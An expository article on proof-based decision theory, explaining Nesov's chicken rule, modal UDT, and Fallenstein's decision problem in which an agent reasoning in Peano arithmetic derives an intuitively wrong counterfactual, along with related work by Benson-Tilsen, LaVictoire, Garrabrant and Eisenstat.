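# Fallenstein on the odd counterfactuals produced by the chicken rule

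## Why would an agent that acts on proofs need the chicken rule?

Proof-based decision theory formally models agents as computer programs that search for mathematical proofs about what each available action would lead to, then take the action for which they can prove the best outcome. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes that action. Vladimir Nesov devised the rule in 2011 to guard against proofs that are valid but useless for making a decision. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented a decision problem in which an agent following the rule is certain about what the better action would lead to, but intuitively wrong.

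The model grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 for cases where the environment depends on what an agent's algorithm outputs, as when somebody predicts the agent's choice by studying its code. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the main difficulty to determinism. A deterministic program returns exactly one output, but to compare its options it must work out what would have happened if it had returned a different one. Such a statement, called a logical counterfactual, has a logically impossible premise. Proof-based decision theory replaces the counterfactual with an ordinary "if … then" statement and checks whether that statement can be proved.

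### Programs, proofs and models

The agent A and the universe U are both programs. In an early version by Vladimir Slepnev, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, U calls A and returns a number, the utility. Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, gives a typical pair in which U returns 10 if A returns the first of two actions and 5 otherwise, while A looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 10. The programs can refer to each other, and A can refer to itself, by quining, a technique that lets a program reconstruct its own text.

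The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Statements about what a program returns can be coded as statements about numbers, so PA can also prove things about A and U. The notation □X means "X is provable in PA". For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. PA is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. In that case, if PA proves that a program returns 5, the program returns 5.

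Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove about its own reliability. If PA proves "if X is provable, then X", then PA proves X. When X is 0 = 1, the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

A model of PA is a structure in which all the axioms of PA hold. The true natural numbers are one such model. The others, called nonstandard models, contain extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers. PA proves exactly the statements that hold in every model. Since PA cannot refute □⊥, there are nonstandard models in which □⊥ holds. In such a model, some extra element meets the arithmetical definition of "a proof of 0 = 1", although it is not a proof anyone could write down.

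### An agent that takes five over ten

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. The agent uses it only to learn whether PA proves a given statement. Without the chicken rule, the agent finds, for every action a, a utility u such that PA proves A = a → U = u, then takes the action with the highest u. With the oracle, the agent no longer needs an earlier version's limit on proof length, which was awkward because nothing in the universe program determined it.

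The arrow is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. So if A does not return a, then A = a → U = u is true for every u. If PA proves that A does not return a, it also proves all of these conditionals, including absurd ones.

In the five-and-ten problem, this leads to a bad decision. U returns 5 if A takes 5 and 10 if A takes 10. LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives an informal version, in which a person who wants money supposes that they will take $5, infers that $5 must then be worth more than $10, and takes the $5. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the formal version as a derivation inside PA, with an asterisk marking the steps that rely on the agent's knowledge of its own search.

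1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, simply from the text of U.
2. PA proves that A finds this proof. (∗)
3. Suppose that □(A = 5). A returns only one value, so □(A ≠ 10).
4. The conditional A = 10 → U = 0 now has a provably false first half, so □(A = 10 → U = 0).
5. A finds the proof of A = 10 → U = 0. (∗)
6. Comparing 5 with 0, A takes 5. PA has thereby proved □(A = 5) → A = 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

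The last step discards the supposition made in the third. If PA is sound, the agent takes 5. The derivation contains nothing false, since "if A takes 10, U returns 0" is true when A does not take 10. But this is a spurious proof. It works only because the agent provably avoids taking 10, and it gives no information about how U treats agents that take 10.

The marked steps infer "A will find that proof" from "a proof exists". Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps cannot always be available, because the same reasoning with the two actions swapped would prove A = 10, and PA would contradict itself. The agent needs to know, for example, that if a proof of A = 10 → U = 0 exists, the agent finds it before any proof that assigns a different utility to taking 10. For an agent with an oracle, the order of its questions plays this role.

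An agent can find a spurious proof first even if nobody chose its search order to cause that. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten UDT, and begins with a deliberately bad design. A separate program supplies the agent with proofs and searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and anything else yields at most 5. In fact, anything else yields 10. If the claim is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and the claim comes true, so by Löb's theorem the claim is provable. The post then describes how this could happen by accident. Suppose U runs a long computation before it returns the 10. The proof that the other action is better must follow that computation and grows longer, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stays short. An agent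 that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first.

### Nesov's rule

The chicken rule adds a step before A looks for any proof about utilities. For each action a, A checks whether PA proves A ≠ a, and if so it returns a immediately. Slepnev's post already includes this step, under the name "play chicken with the universe", and credits the basic idea to Nesov and Slepnev jointly. In a comment there, Nesov dates the explicit rule to April 2011, in the wording "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

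If PA proved A ≠ a, the chicken rule would make A return a, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, this never happens, so PA doesn't prove A ≠ a for any action, and the agent always goes on to the ordinary search. The five-and-ten derivation now fails after the third step. The supposition □(A = 5) still gives □(A ≠ 10), but an agent that checks 10 first now responds by taking 10. PA can therefore no longer derive □(A = 5) → A = 5, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

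Slepnev illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresees that the agent will take only the second box, and is otherwise empty. Let A = 1 mean taking only the second box and A = 2 mean taking both. From the text of U alone, PA proves that A = 1 gives 1,000,000 and A = 2 gives 1,000. If PA also proved that A = 1 gives, say, 42, the two conditionals about A = 1 would together imply A ≠ 1, the rule would make A return 1, and PA would be unsound. So the agent finds only the intended utility for each action and takes only the second box.

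All of this assumes that the formal system is sound, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Slepnev at first wrote that the agent's move would make the system inconsistent, then corrected this to "unsound" after a reader objected. If PA is consistent, for example, then PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent, but it is unsound because the added axiom is false. PA cannot prove its own soundness, so people who study the agent can conclude that the rule never fires, but the agent's own proof system cannot prove it.

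A comment under Slepnev's post shows that PA proves the chicken rule fires on the first action A checks if and only if PA is inconsistent. Call that action a. PA proves □(A ≠ a) → A = a, because the rule is written into A's code. If PA proved A ≠ a, it would also prove □(A ≠ a), and therefore A = a, a contradiction. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(A ≠ a) → □⊥. The converse holds because an inconsistent theory proves everything. The rule never fires in the standard natural numbers, but it does fire in the nonstandard models where □⊥ holds, and Fallenstein's decision problem exploits those models.

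Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the rule to the proof that no program can decide whether every other program halts. In that proof, a program defeats a supposed universal predictor by simulating it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. The chicken rule uses the same method against the agent's own proof system, which leaves that system too weak to predict the agent's decision.

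Nesov also describes a version that needs no oracle. Suppose the honest proofs about each action have length at most L, and the agent goes through proofs in order of length. A spurious proof within that length would combine with the honest one into a proof of A ≠ a at most a few steps longer than 2L. An agent that applies the rule to all proofs up to that length is safe, provided PA is sound, but its designer has to know L. A commenter, endoself, added that the cut-off is part of the agent's program, so raising it might lengthen the proofs it has to cover. Nesov agreed that L must be an upper bound that still holds after the change.

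### Searching from the best outcome down

A later formulation drops the explicit rule. Slepnev, again as cousin_it (2017), rewrote the agent in provability logic (GL), the modal logic whose theorems are the general laws of provability in PA, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. Readers were discussing the post as early as November 2014. In the smallest case, A is the sentence "the agent acts", O is the sentence "the good outcome occurs", and the agent is defined by A ↔ □(A → O), so it acts if and only if acting provably brings the good outcome. If O is the same as A, then A is true and the agent gets the good outcome. If O is the negation of A, then A is equivalent to □⊥, which is false, so the agent refrains and again gets the good outcome.

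The general version is modal UDT. Soares and Fallenstein state the equivalent program, which sorts the outcomes from best to worst:

- For each outcome u, starting with the best, go through the actions a in a fixed order.
- If PA proves A = a → U = u, return a and stop.
- If the search ends without a proof, return a default action.

In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT starts with the outcome 10. Suppose it tries the action 5 first. PA could prove A = 5 → U = 10 only by proving A ≠ 5, but then the agent would return 5, making PA unsound. Since PA is sound, no such proof exists. The agent then tries the action 10, proves A = 10 → U = 10, and stops before searching for proofs about the outcomes 5 or 0. A spurious proof that an action led to a bad outcome misled the earlier agent, but modal UDT never searches for such a proof when it can prove that another action leads to a better outcome.

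Abram Demski remarked in a comment that this "implicitly contains a sort of chicken rule". If the agent provably avoids an action, it is also provable that the action leads to the best outcome, which gives the agent reason to take it. The protection is a little weaker than under Nesov's rule. Soares and Fallenstein write that PA then cannot prove of any option that the agent will not choose it, but Fallenstein had earlier noted an exception in a comment on cousin_it's post. If the agent considers the action 10 first, it finds a proof at the first question. PA can verify this and so proves A = 10, hence A ≠ 5, hence the spurious A = 5 → U = 10. This does no harm, because the agent already gets 10. Fallenstein's corrected statement is that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

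### Is there any other safe way to search?

Benson-Tilsen proved that, for one class of agents, the chicken rule is the only way to guarantee the best action. These agents have finitely many actions and a halting oracle. For each action, they go through a list of possible utilities in order and record the first one that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the action yields. They then take the action with the highest recorded utility, breaking ties by a fixed rule. The result assumes that the universe responds only to the action taken, not to the program that chose it, and that PA can prove what each action yields.

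For each action, such an agent records either the true utility or the first utility on its list for that action. If it can prove a false utility, that proof and the proof of the true utility together prove that the agent doesn't take the action. Every conditional about the action is then provable, including the first one the agent checks, so it records the first utility on the list. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true utilities and the first utility on each list. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes 5 if the list for taking 5 starts with 5 and the list for taking 10 starts with 0. If both lists start with 10, it takes 10.

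A designer may know the actions and the possible outcomes but not which action leads to which. Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that the agent is then guaranteed the best available utility only if every list begins with a value at least as high as any possible outcome, which can be the highest possible outcome or a formal infinity. If some list begins lower, another action may yield more than the lowest first value. A Löbian argument like the one above then makes the agent avoid the action whose list begins with that value, however much utility it would have yielded. Starting every list at the top is another form of playing chicken, because the agent records the highest possible value for an action it provably avoids. The corollary leaves open whether other orders work in some universes, and it covers only agents that reason solely by deduction with an oracle.

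Benson-Tilsen was still dissatisfied with the rule, because an agent that plays chicken seems to undermine its own self-knowledge on purpose and because the rule doesn't extend well to agents that reason with probabilities. Benson-Tilsen calls the corollary "some small evidence" that the first problem may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

It was also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the clause. The clause never fires, so an agent that judged each line of its code by what it does when the program runs would see no use for this one, although removing it can make the Löbian argument work again. Modal UDT has no such clause, but the order of its search serves the same purpose, and an agent that could edit its code could change that order too.

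## How does Fallenstein's example lead the agent to the worse action?

Fallenstein's problem is a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the better action comes with a condition. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. (The original version only ranked the three outcomes, and Fallenstein attached these payoffs later.)

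If PA is sound, it can't prove that an agent doesn't take action 1 when the agent does take it, so the condition never lowers the payoff and any agent that takes action 1 gets 10. The simplest example is a program that returns action 1 without any reasoning. PA could prove that this program doesn't take action 1 only if PA were inconsistent, so the program gets 10. Modal UDT, which searches for proofs from the best outcome down, takes action 2 and gets 5.

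### The proof

Let A1 and A2 mean that the agent takes action 1 or action 2, and let U1, U2 and U3 mean that it gets 10, 5 or 0. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the problem is:

- U1 = A1 ∧ ¬□¬A1
- U2 = A2
- U3 = A1 ∧ □¬A1

The expression ¬□¬A1 means that PA does not rule out action 1, or equivalently that the agent takes action 1 in at least one model of PA. Fallenstein therefore also paraphrases the rule: action 1 brings the best outcome if it "was possible" for the agent to take it, and the worst outcome if it wasn't.

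These definitions are circular, because the outcome depends on the agent and the agent reasons about the outcome. Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* includes the theorem that if a sentence refers to itself only inside □, its circular definition has a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Modal UDT meets this condition because it learns about outcomes only by checking what PA proves.

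Fallenstein's central claim is that GL proves A1 → □¬A1, meaning that if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to derive this statement from the assumption that it is provable.

1. Assume that PA proves A1 → □¬A1.
2. By the definition of U3, PA then also proves A1 → U3.
3. Now suppose that the agent takes action 1. PA proves A2 → U2 directly from the definition of U2, so the search ends at that question at the latest. The agent never gets as far as asking about the outcome 0 or falling back on its default action.
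4. The agent must therefore have taken action 1 because it found a proof of A1 → U1 or of A1 → U2.
5. The three outcomes exclude one another. Either of those proofs, combined with the proof of A1 → U3, gives a proof that the agent does not take action 1. So □¬A1 holds.
6. Steps 3 to 5 derive A1 → □¬A1 from the assumption in step 1. By Löb's theorem, A1 → □¬A1 is provable without the assumption.

It follows that PA proves A1 → U3, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". If the agent took action 1, PA would prove that it doesn't, and so would be unsound. So the agent takes action 2. It finds no proof that either action yields 10, then finds the proof that action 2 yields 5, and stops searching.

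The proof of A1 → U3 is not spurious, because PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. If PA proved ¬A1, it would also prove A1 → U1, and the agent would then take action 1. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argued that when modal UDT reasons about itself and misses the best outcome, "the only proofs found will be genuine implications". By that standard, the proof that action 1 leads to 0 is genuine, even though every agent that actually takes action 1 gets 10.

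### The worlds in which the agent takes action 1

PA proves exactly what holds in all its models, so what it proves about action 1 is what happens in every model in which the agent takes action 1. Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* describes these models as the "impossible possible worlds" that the agent uses to evaluate its actions.

For the action the agent really takes, the true natural numbers are one of these worlds. For any other action, all of these worlds are nonstandard, and something in them must make the agent act differently. Typically, a nonstandard "proof" that the agent does not take the action triggers the chicken rule, or the search order that replaces it. In Fallenstein's problem, the same "proof" also reduces the payoff of action 1 to 0.

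Provability logic makes it possible to calculate what happens in these worlds. Arbital's *Provability logic* explains that GL proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in every finite structure of a certain kind, made of worlds ranked by how long a chain of other worlds lies below them. For sentences built only from □, ⊥ and the logical connectives, it is enough to consider a single ladder of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, a correspondence that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, mention as a folk theorem. The rules are:

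- □X holds at a level if X holds at all lower levels.
- PA proves X if X holds at every level.
- X is true of the natural numbers if it holds at all levels from some point on.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so □X holds there for every X, including ⊥. Level 0 corresponds to models in which PA is inconsistent. At level 1, □⊥ fails but □□⊥ holds, so PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent.

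Fallenstein's post contains no table of levels. The one below applies these rules to modal UDT when it considers action 1 before action 2.

| Level | Does □¬A1 hold? | First proof that the agent finds | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | action 1 yields 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | action 2 yields 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 and above | no | action 2 yields 5 | 2 | 5 |

At level 0 everything is provable, including that action 1 yields 10, which the agent checks first, so it takes action 1. But □¬A1 also holds, so the payoff is 0. At level 1, a statement is provable if it holds at level 0. "Action 1 yields 10" fails there, but "action 2 yields 10" holds because the agent does not take action 2 at level 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 based on a spurious proof and gets 5. From level 2 on, both statements about the outcome 10 have failed at some lower level, so the agent takes action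 2 for the right reason, and so does the real agent. PA proves that action 1 leads to 0 because the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where the payoff is 0.

Reversing the order of the actions doesn't help. The agent then takes action 2 at level 0 and action 1 only at level 1. At level 1, □¬A1 holds because the agent didn't take action 1 at level 0, so the payoff is again 0 and the real agent still takes action 2. An agent with Nesov's explicit chicken rule behaves the same way, whichever action it checks first.

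The ordinary five-and-ten problem involves equally strange worlds. If modal UDT considers taking the 5 first, it takes the 5 at level 0 and the 10 at every higher level. All its evidence about taking the 5 therefore comes from a world in which PA is inconsistent. The payoff in that world is still correctly 5, because it depends only on the action. In Fallenstein's problem the payoff also depends on □¬A1, which has a different truth value in the worlds where the agent imagines taking action 1 than in the real world.

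### Would a stronger proof system help?

The agent went wrong at a level where PA is inconsistent, so an obvious remedy is to let it assume that PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues define a sequence of systems that do this. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n proves whatever holds at level n and above, so an agent that uses PA+1 ignores level 0.

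Fallenstein says of this remedy that modal UDT takes action 2 even with a stronger proof system, but also that the proof works only for PA and that an agent with a stronger system fails on an analogous problem written for that system. These remarks are hard to reconcile. Recalculating the levels shows that the agent's choice depends on which action it considers first. Each cell below gives the action and then the payoff for an agent that uses PA+1.

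| Level | Same problem, action 1 considered first | Same problem, action 2 considered first | Problem refers to PA+1, action 1 considered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, pays 0 | 2, pays 5 | 1, pays 0 |
| 1 | 1, pays 10 | 2, pays 5 | 1, pays 0 |
| 2 | 1, pays 10 | 1, pays 0 | 2, pays 5 |
| 3 and above | 1, pays 10 | 2, pays 5 | 2, pays 5 |

Fallenstein's own description of the agent puts action 1 first, and in that case the remedy works on the unchanged problem, by another Löbian argument. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes action 1. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove the opposite, so PA+1 proves that action 1 yields 10. The agent looks for this proof first, so it takes action 1. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the agent gets 10.

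If the agent considers action 2 first, this argument fails. A proof that the agent takes action 1 also proves that it does not take action 2, which gives a spurious proof that action 2 yields 10. The agent would find that proof first and take action 2. It therefore takes action 1 only at level 2, and gets 0 there. The real agent takes action 2. Moving further up the tower doesn't change this, because an agent that uses PA+n and considers action 2 first takes action 1 only at level n+1, where □¬A1 again holds.

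In the last column's version of the problem, action 1 yields 0 if PA+1, rather than PA, proves that the agent does not take it. The agent then fails even when it considers action 1 first. Fallenstein's original proof still works with PA+1 in place of PA, and one can write a corresponding problem for every higher system.

### Why the optimality theorem does not apply

Fallenstein had a theorem that suggested stronger proof systems were the right remedy. It applies to provably extensional decision problems, where GL proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

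To prove this, Fallenstein takes φ to be a list of the outcomes obtained by the simplest programs, those that always take one particular action. Since the problem is provably extensional, PA plus φ proves that modal UDT would get the listed outcome for whichever action it took. The agent searches from the best outcome down, so it stops no later than the best listed outcome. It cannot stop earlier, because PA plus φ is sound and no agent gets a better outcome than that.

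No single statement φ works for every problem, because for any version of modal UDT, one can construct an "evil" problem that calculates what that version would do and rewards only agents that do something else. That version fails, although an agent with a stronger proof system can succeed. A comment on Fallenstein's follow-up, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, reports that Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff reduced φ to a statement of consistency, so some system in the tower PA+n is enough for each provably extensional problem. The comment adds that the result should also hold for agents that play chicken explicitly.

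In Fallenstein's problem, φ would state that a program that always takes action 1 gets 10 and one that always takes action 2 gets 5. This amounts to saying that PA is consistent, so the theorem would imply that the agent should use PA+1. But an agent that uses PA+1 and considers action 2 first gets only 5. The theorem therefore cannot apply to this problem.

Fallenstein suspected that the problem was not provably extensional but had not tried to prove it. The levels provide a short proof, using one program that always takes action 1 and another that takes action 1 if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent at level 1, so both programs take action 1 there. The first program also takes action 1 at level 0, so □¬A1 fails for it at level 1, and it gets 10. The second program does not take action 1 at level 0, so □¬A1 holds for it at level 1, and it gets 0. The programs take the same action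 at level 1 but get different outcomes, so GL cannot prove that the outcome depends only on the action.

Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simpler, related problem in which action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. An agent that uses PA again takes action 2, because it takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent. But this payoff does not depend on what PA proves about the agent, so the problem is provably extensional. With PA+1, modal UDT gets 10 whichever action it considers first.

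Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, worked out with Herreshoff a more general obstacle for problems that depend on proofs about the agent. It involves two problems, each with actions a and b. In the first, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes a, and in the second, if and only if PA proves that it takes b. A program that always takes a succeeds in the first problem, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second. LaVictoire proved that no modal decision theory, a procedure that gets information about its problem only by checking what is provable, succeeds in both.

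At level 0 every statement of the form □X holds in either problem, so the procedure gets the same answers in both and takes the same action. But succeeding in the first problem requires taking a at every level, including level 0, and succeeding in the second requires taking b at every level, so the procedure can't succeed in both.

Fallenstein and Soares found a related difficulty when they wrote a program that calculates what modal UDT does. They tried a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor puts the million dollars in the box if and only if it can prove that the agent will take only that box. Modal UDT took its default action, whichever action that was.

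LaVictoire's problems, unlike Fallenstein's, can give different outcomes to real agents that take the same action. A program that takes action a if and only if PA is consistent does take a, but PA cannot prove this, so the program gets the bad outcome in the first problem. In Fallenstein's problem, all real agents that take action 1 get 10. The payoff of 0 occurs only in nonstandard models, but those are the only models in which modal UDT takes action 1 when it searches in PA.

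## Can proofs tell us what would have happened otherwise?

Fallenstein thought this example mattered mainly because it also misleads an observer who uses proofs to judge whether the agent chose well. The lost payoff was a lesser concern, since every version of modal UDT does badly on the much simpler "evil" problem written against it.

### Another agent, or the same agent acting otherwise

An agent uses first-person counterfactuals to decide what to do, while an observer uses third-person ones to ask whether some other agent should have acted differently. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein separates two questions the observer might be asking. The first, a physical counterfactual, is how a different program would do in the agent's place. The second, a logical counterfactual, is what would have followed if the same program had returned a different output.

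The optimality theorem for modal UDT uses physical counterfactuals. When Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Kenny Easwaran worked on the first version, they discussed both physical and logical counterfactuals, and chose the physical kind because it was easier to reason about. But Fallenstein thought the logical kind was what "we really care about".

The evil problems show how much the two can differ. The LessWrong user drnickbone first described them in words, and Fallenstein wrote them in provability logic. Each problem gives the best outcome only to players that act differently from the agent it targets, so a trivial program that always takes the other action does better than that agent.

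The target therefore fails by the physical standard. But if the target had returned the other action, the calculation inside the problem would have returned it too, and the two would still have matched. The target could not have done better by acting differently, so it made no mistake by the logical standard.

### Fallenstein's definition

Soares had proposed an algorithm, GlobalUDT, that takes an agent and a universe and reports what the agent should have done. It breaks down for an agent that has three possible actions and always takes the third. PA proves that this agent does not take the first action, which makes every proof about that action's outcome spurious. Fallenstein's definition excludes such proofs. Action i leads to outcome j if:

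- PA proves A_i → U_j, and
- PA does not prove ¬A_i.

Sometimes the definition gives no answer. If PA proves ¬A_i, there is no model of PA in which the agent takes action i, and Fallenstein says we "don't have enough counterfactuals". If PA proves neither ¬A_i nor any statement of the form A_i → U_j, then action i has different outcomes in different models, and the counterfactuals are ambiguous.

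Soares's agent has too few counterfactuals, and Fallenstein considers "no answer" the right result for it. The universe might be written in provability logic as a formula such as ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤), where ⊤ stands for a true statement and ⊥ for a false one. Some of these symbols may be outputs of the agent, but the formula doesn't show which ones, so we can't tell what to change.

Fallenstein's example of ambiguity is a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. Modal UDT, considering action 1 first, takes action 1 at level 0, where it is the wrong choice, and again at level 2, where it is the right one. PA therefore proves no particular outcome for action 1. The real agent takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome. (PA proves that action 2 brings the bad outcome, because the agent would have taken action 1 if PA were inconsistent. Fallenstein wrote instead that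 the agent proves nothing about either action and falls back on its default.) Still, an observer could tell from the missing answer about action 1 not to expect a good choice.

Fallenstein calls an agent and its universe "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome. In that case modal UDT always takes an action that leads to the best of these outcomes. It can't find a proof that an action yields anything better, since that action would then lead to the better outcome. It also stops searching no later than when it reaches the best one. Fallenstein extends the result to cases where some action provably yields the best outcome of all. This covers the harmless exception in which modal UDT provably avoids an action but already gets that outcome.

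Fallenstein called this optimality result "rather trivial", but it was useful for identifying the cases in which we should expect modal UDT to choose well.

### A wrong answer without a warning

The decision problem with payoffs 10, 5 and 0 is fully informative, because PA proves an outcome for each action and neither proof is spurious. By the definition, action 1 leads to 0 and action 2 leads to 5, so action 2 is optimal.

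As with the evil problems, a trivial program does better than modal UDT, yet the agent makes no mistake by the proof-based definition. That is the right result for the evil problems, because the calculation that punishes the agent would have changed if the agent had acted differently. In Fallenstein's problem, however, the agent loses the 10 only if PA proves something false about it. Taking action 1 would not have made PA unsound, so intuitively the agent would have received 10.

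Using a stronger theory does not fix the definition. LaVictoire suggested in a comment that the observer might add any true assumption to PA before looking for proofs. But if modal UDT considers action 1 first, it takes action 1 only where PA is inconsistent. PA+1 therefore proves that it does not take action 1 and provides no useful counterfactual, so the wrong answer from PA is still the only one. Fallenstein replied with an idea for an agent that would start with PA and move on to PA+1 and beyond whenever its counterfactuals were ambiguous. In this problem they are not ambiguous, so that agent would never move past PA.

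### Garrabrant's conjecture

Fallenstein's definition depends only on whether a proof exists. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed comparing proof lengths. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

The five-and-ten problem shows why comparing proof lengths is attractive. A proof that taking the 10 yields 10 needs only a few lines from the text of the universe program. A spurious proof that it yields 0 also has to work through the agent's own search. If the agent provably takes the 5, both statements are provable, but the sensible one has the shorter proof.

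Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. "Legitimate" refers to an intuition, which Garrabrant illustrated with Newcomb's problem, where "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes" whether or not I am someone who takes both. "Much shorter" could provisionally mean half the length. Garrabrant also did not specify a proof system, so that nobody could refute the conjecture with a statement that PA cannot prove but a stronger system proves quickly. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but after many failed attempts to find a counterexample, they began to call it the "trolljecture".

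Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample and posted it as a comment. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* simplifies it to the problem in which action 2 yields 5 and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent, A, is simpler than modal UDT. It takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and action 2 otherwise.

PA is consistent, so intuitively A would get 10 by taking action 1. Eisenstat shows that PA nevertheless proves A = 1 → U = 0. The proof relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent theory containing PA can prove its own consistency if a program can list the theory's axioms.

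1. Working in PA, suppose that A = 1 and U ≠ 0.
2. PA must be consistent, because otherwise U would have returned 0.
3. From A's code, A takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
4. PA can check that this proof exists and that A acts on it, so PA also proves A = 1. Together with the previous step, PA proves U = 10.
5. If PA also proved A = 1 → U = 0, it would prove U = 0 as well and be inconsistent. So it does not prove A = 1 → U = 0.
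6. This means that adding "A = 1 and U ≠ 0" to PA as an axiom produces no contradiction.
7. The theory consisting of PA and that axiom has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is inconsistent.
8. PA therefore refutes "A = 1 and U ≠ 0", which is to say that it proves A = 1 → U = 0.

PA has no proof of the opposite, A = 1 → U ≠ 0, because in a model where PA is inconsistent, A's search succeeds trivially, A takes action 1, and U returns 0. If a missing proof counts as infinitely long, the conjecture implies that A would have received 0 if it had taken action 1. By the same reasoning, the conjecture implies that PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat allows that someone might be unsure between 0 and 10 here, but finds it surprising that any account of counterfactuals should give 0 with certainty.

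One could object that the conjecture compares two proofs, while here there is only one. Eisenstat answers this by limiting A's search to proofs of at most n symbols. The proof of A = 1 → U = 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. A = 1 → U = 10 is now also provable in PA, by simulating A to show that it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than n symbols, since A would have taken action 1 if it had found it.

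In a reply to Eisenstat's original comment, Fallenstein wrote that the problem about playing chicken also refutes the conjecture. Since PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and does not prove that it yields 10, the conjecture implies that the counterfactual "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" is correct.

### Reasoning from the action back to its cause

Eisenstat finds the fault in the third step of the proof, which infers from A's taking action 1 that its search succeeded. This reasons from effect to cause, since the successful search would have caused the action. The inference is logically valid, but it is not what people mean when they ask what would have happened if A had taken action 1. Fallenstein's proof contains the same kind of step. It assumes that the agent takes action 1 and infers which proofs the agent must have found.

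Eisenstat compares this with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To work out what would happen if somebody set a variable to a new value, one cuts the arrows leading into it and recalculates only the variables that depend on it. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Eisenstat's example shows that logic still lacks a good equivalent of cutting the arrows.

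Formal tests do not easily detect the fault. A participant in the May workshop read "y would hold if x did" as □(x → y) and tested this reading against three axioms for causal counterfactuals that David Galles and Judea Pearl published in 1998. Two always hold. One requires that x would hold if x did, and the other requires that adding something to the supposition makes no difference if it would have held anyway. Neither restricts the direction of the reasoning, so neither excludes Eisenstat's proof. The third, reversibility, requires that if x and w together would bring about y, and x and y together would bring about w, then x alone would bring about y. This can fail, for instance when x is trivially true and y and w are both the statement that PA is consistent, but the participant was not sure that a logical counterfactual should satisfy it.

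A more direct remedy would be to arrange logical statements themselves in a causal network. Putting the agent's decision first and treating everything that provably follows from it as an effect repeats the original mistake, because it makes PA's inconsistency an effect of taking action 1. In a later discussion, Eisenstat doubted that there was any objective order to find, since it seemed absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. An order based on what the agent already knows has trouble with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees what is in the boxes before it chooses but must still ask what they would have contained if it chose differently.

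Some comments on the conjecture considered whether the odd counterfactual might be legitimate. Eisenstat suggested that counterfactuals might depend on a state of knowledge. People who study the agent know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, but PA does not prove this, so an agent that reasons in PA could think that it controls whether PA is consistent. Another commenter suggested that the agent might consistently reason that choosing the risky action of its own free will "thereby causes Peano Arithmetic to be inconsistent". That commenter "mostly" did not accept the argument but thought it a slight defence of the counterfactual.

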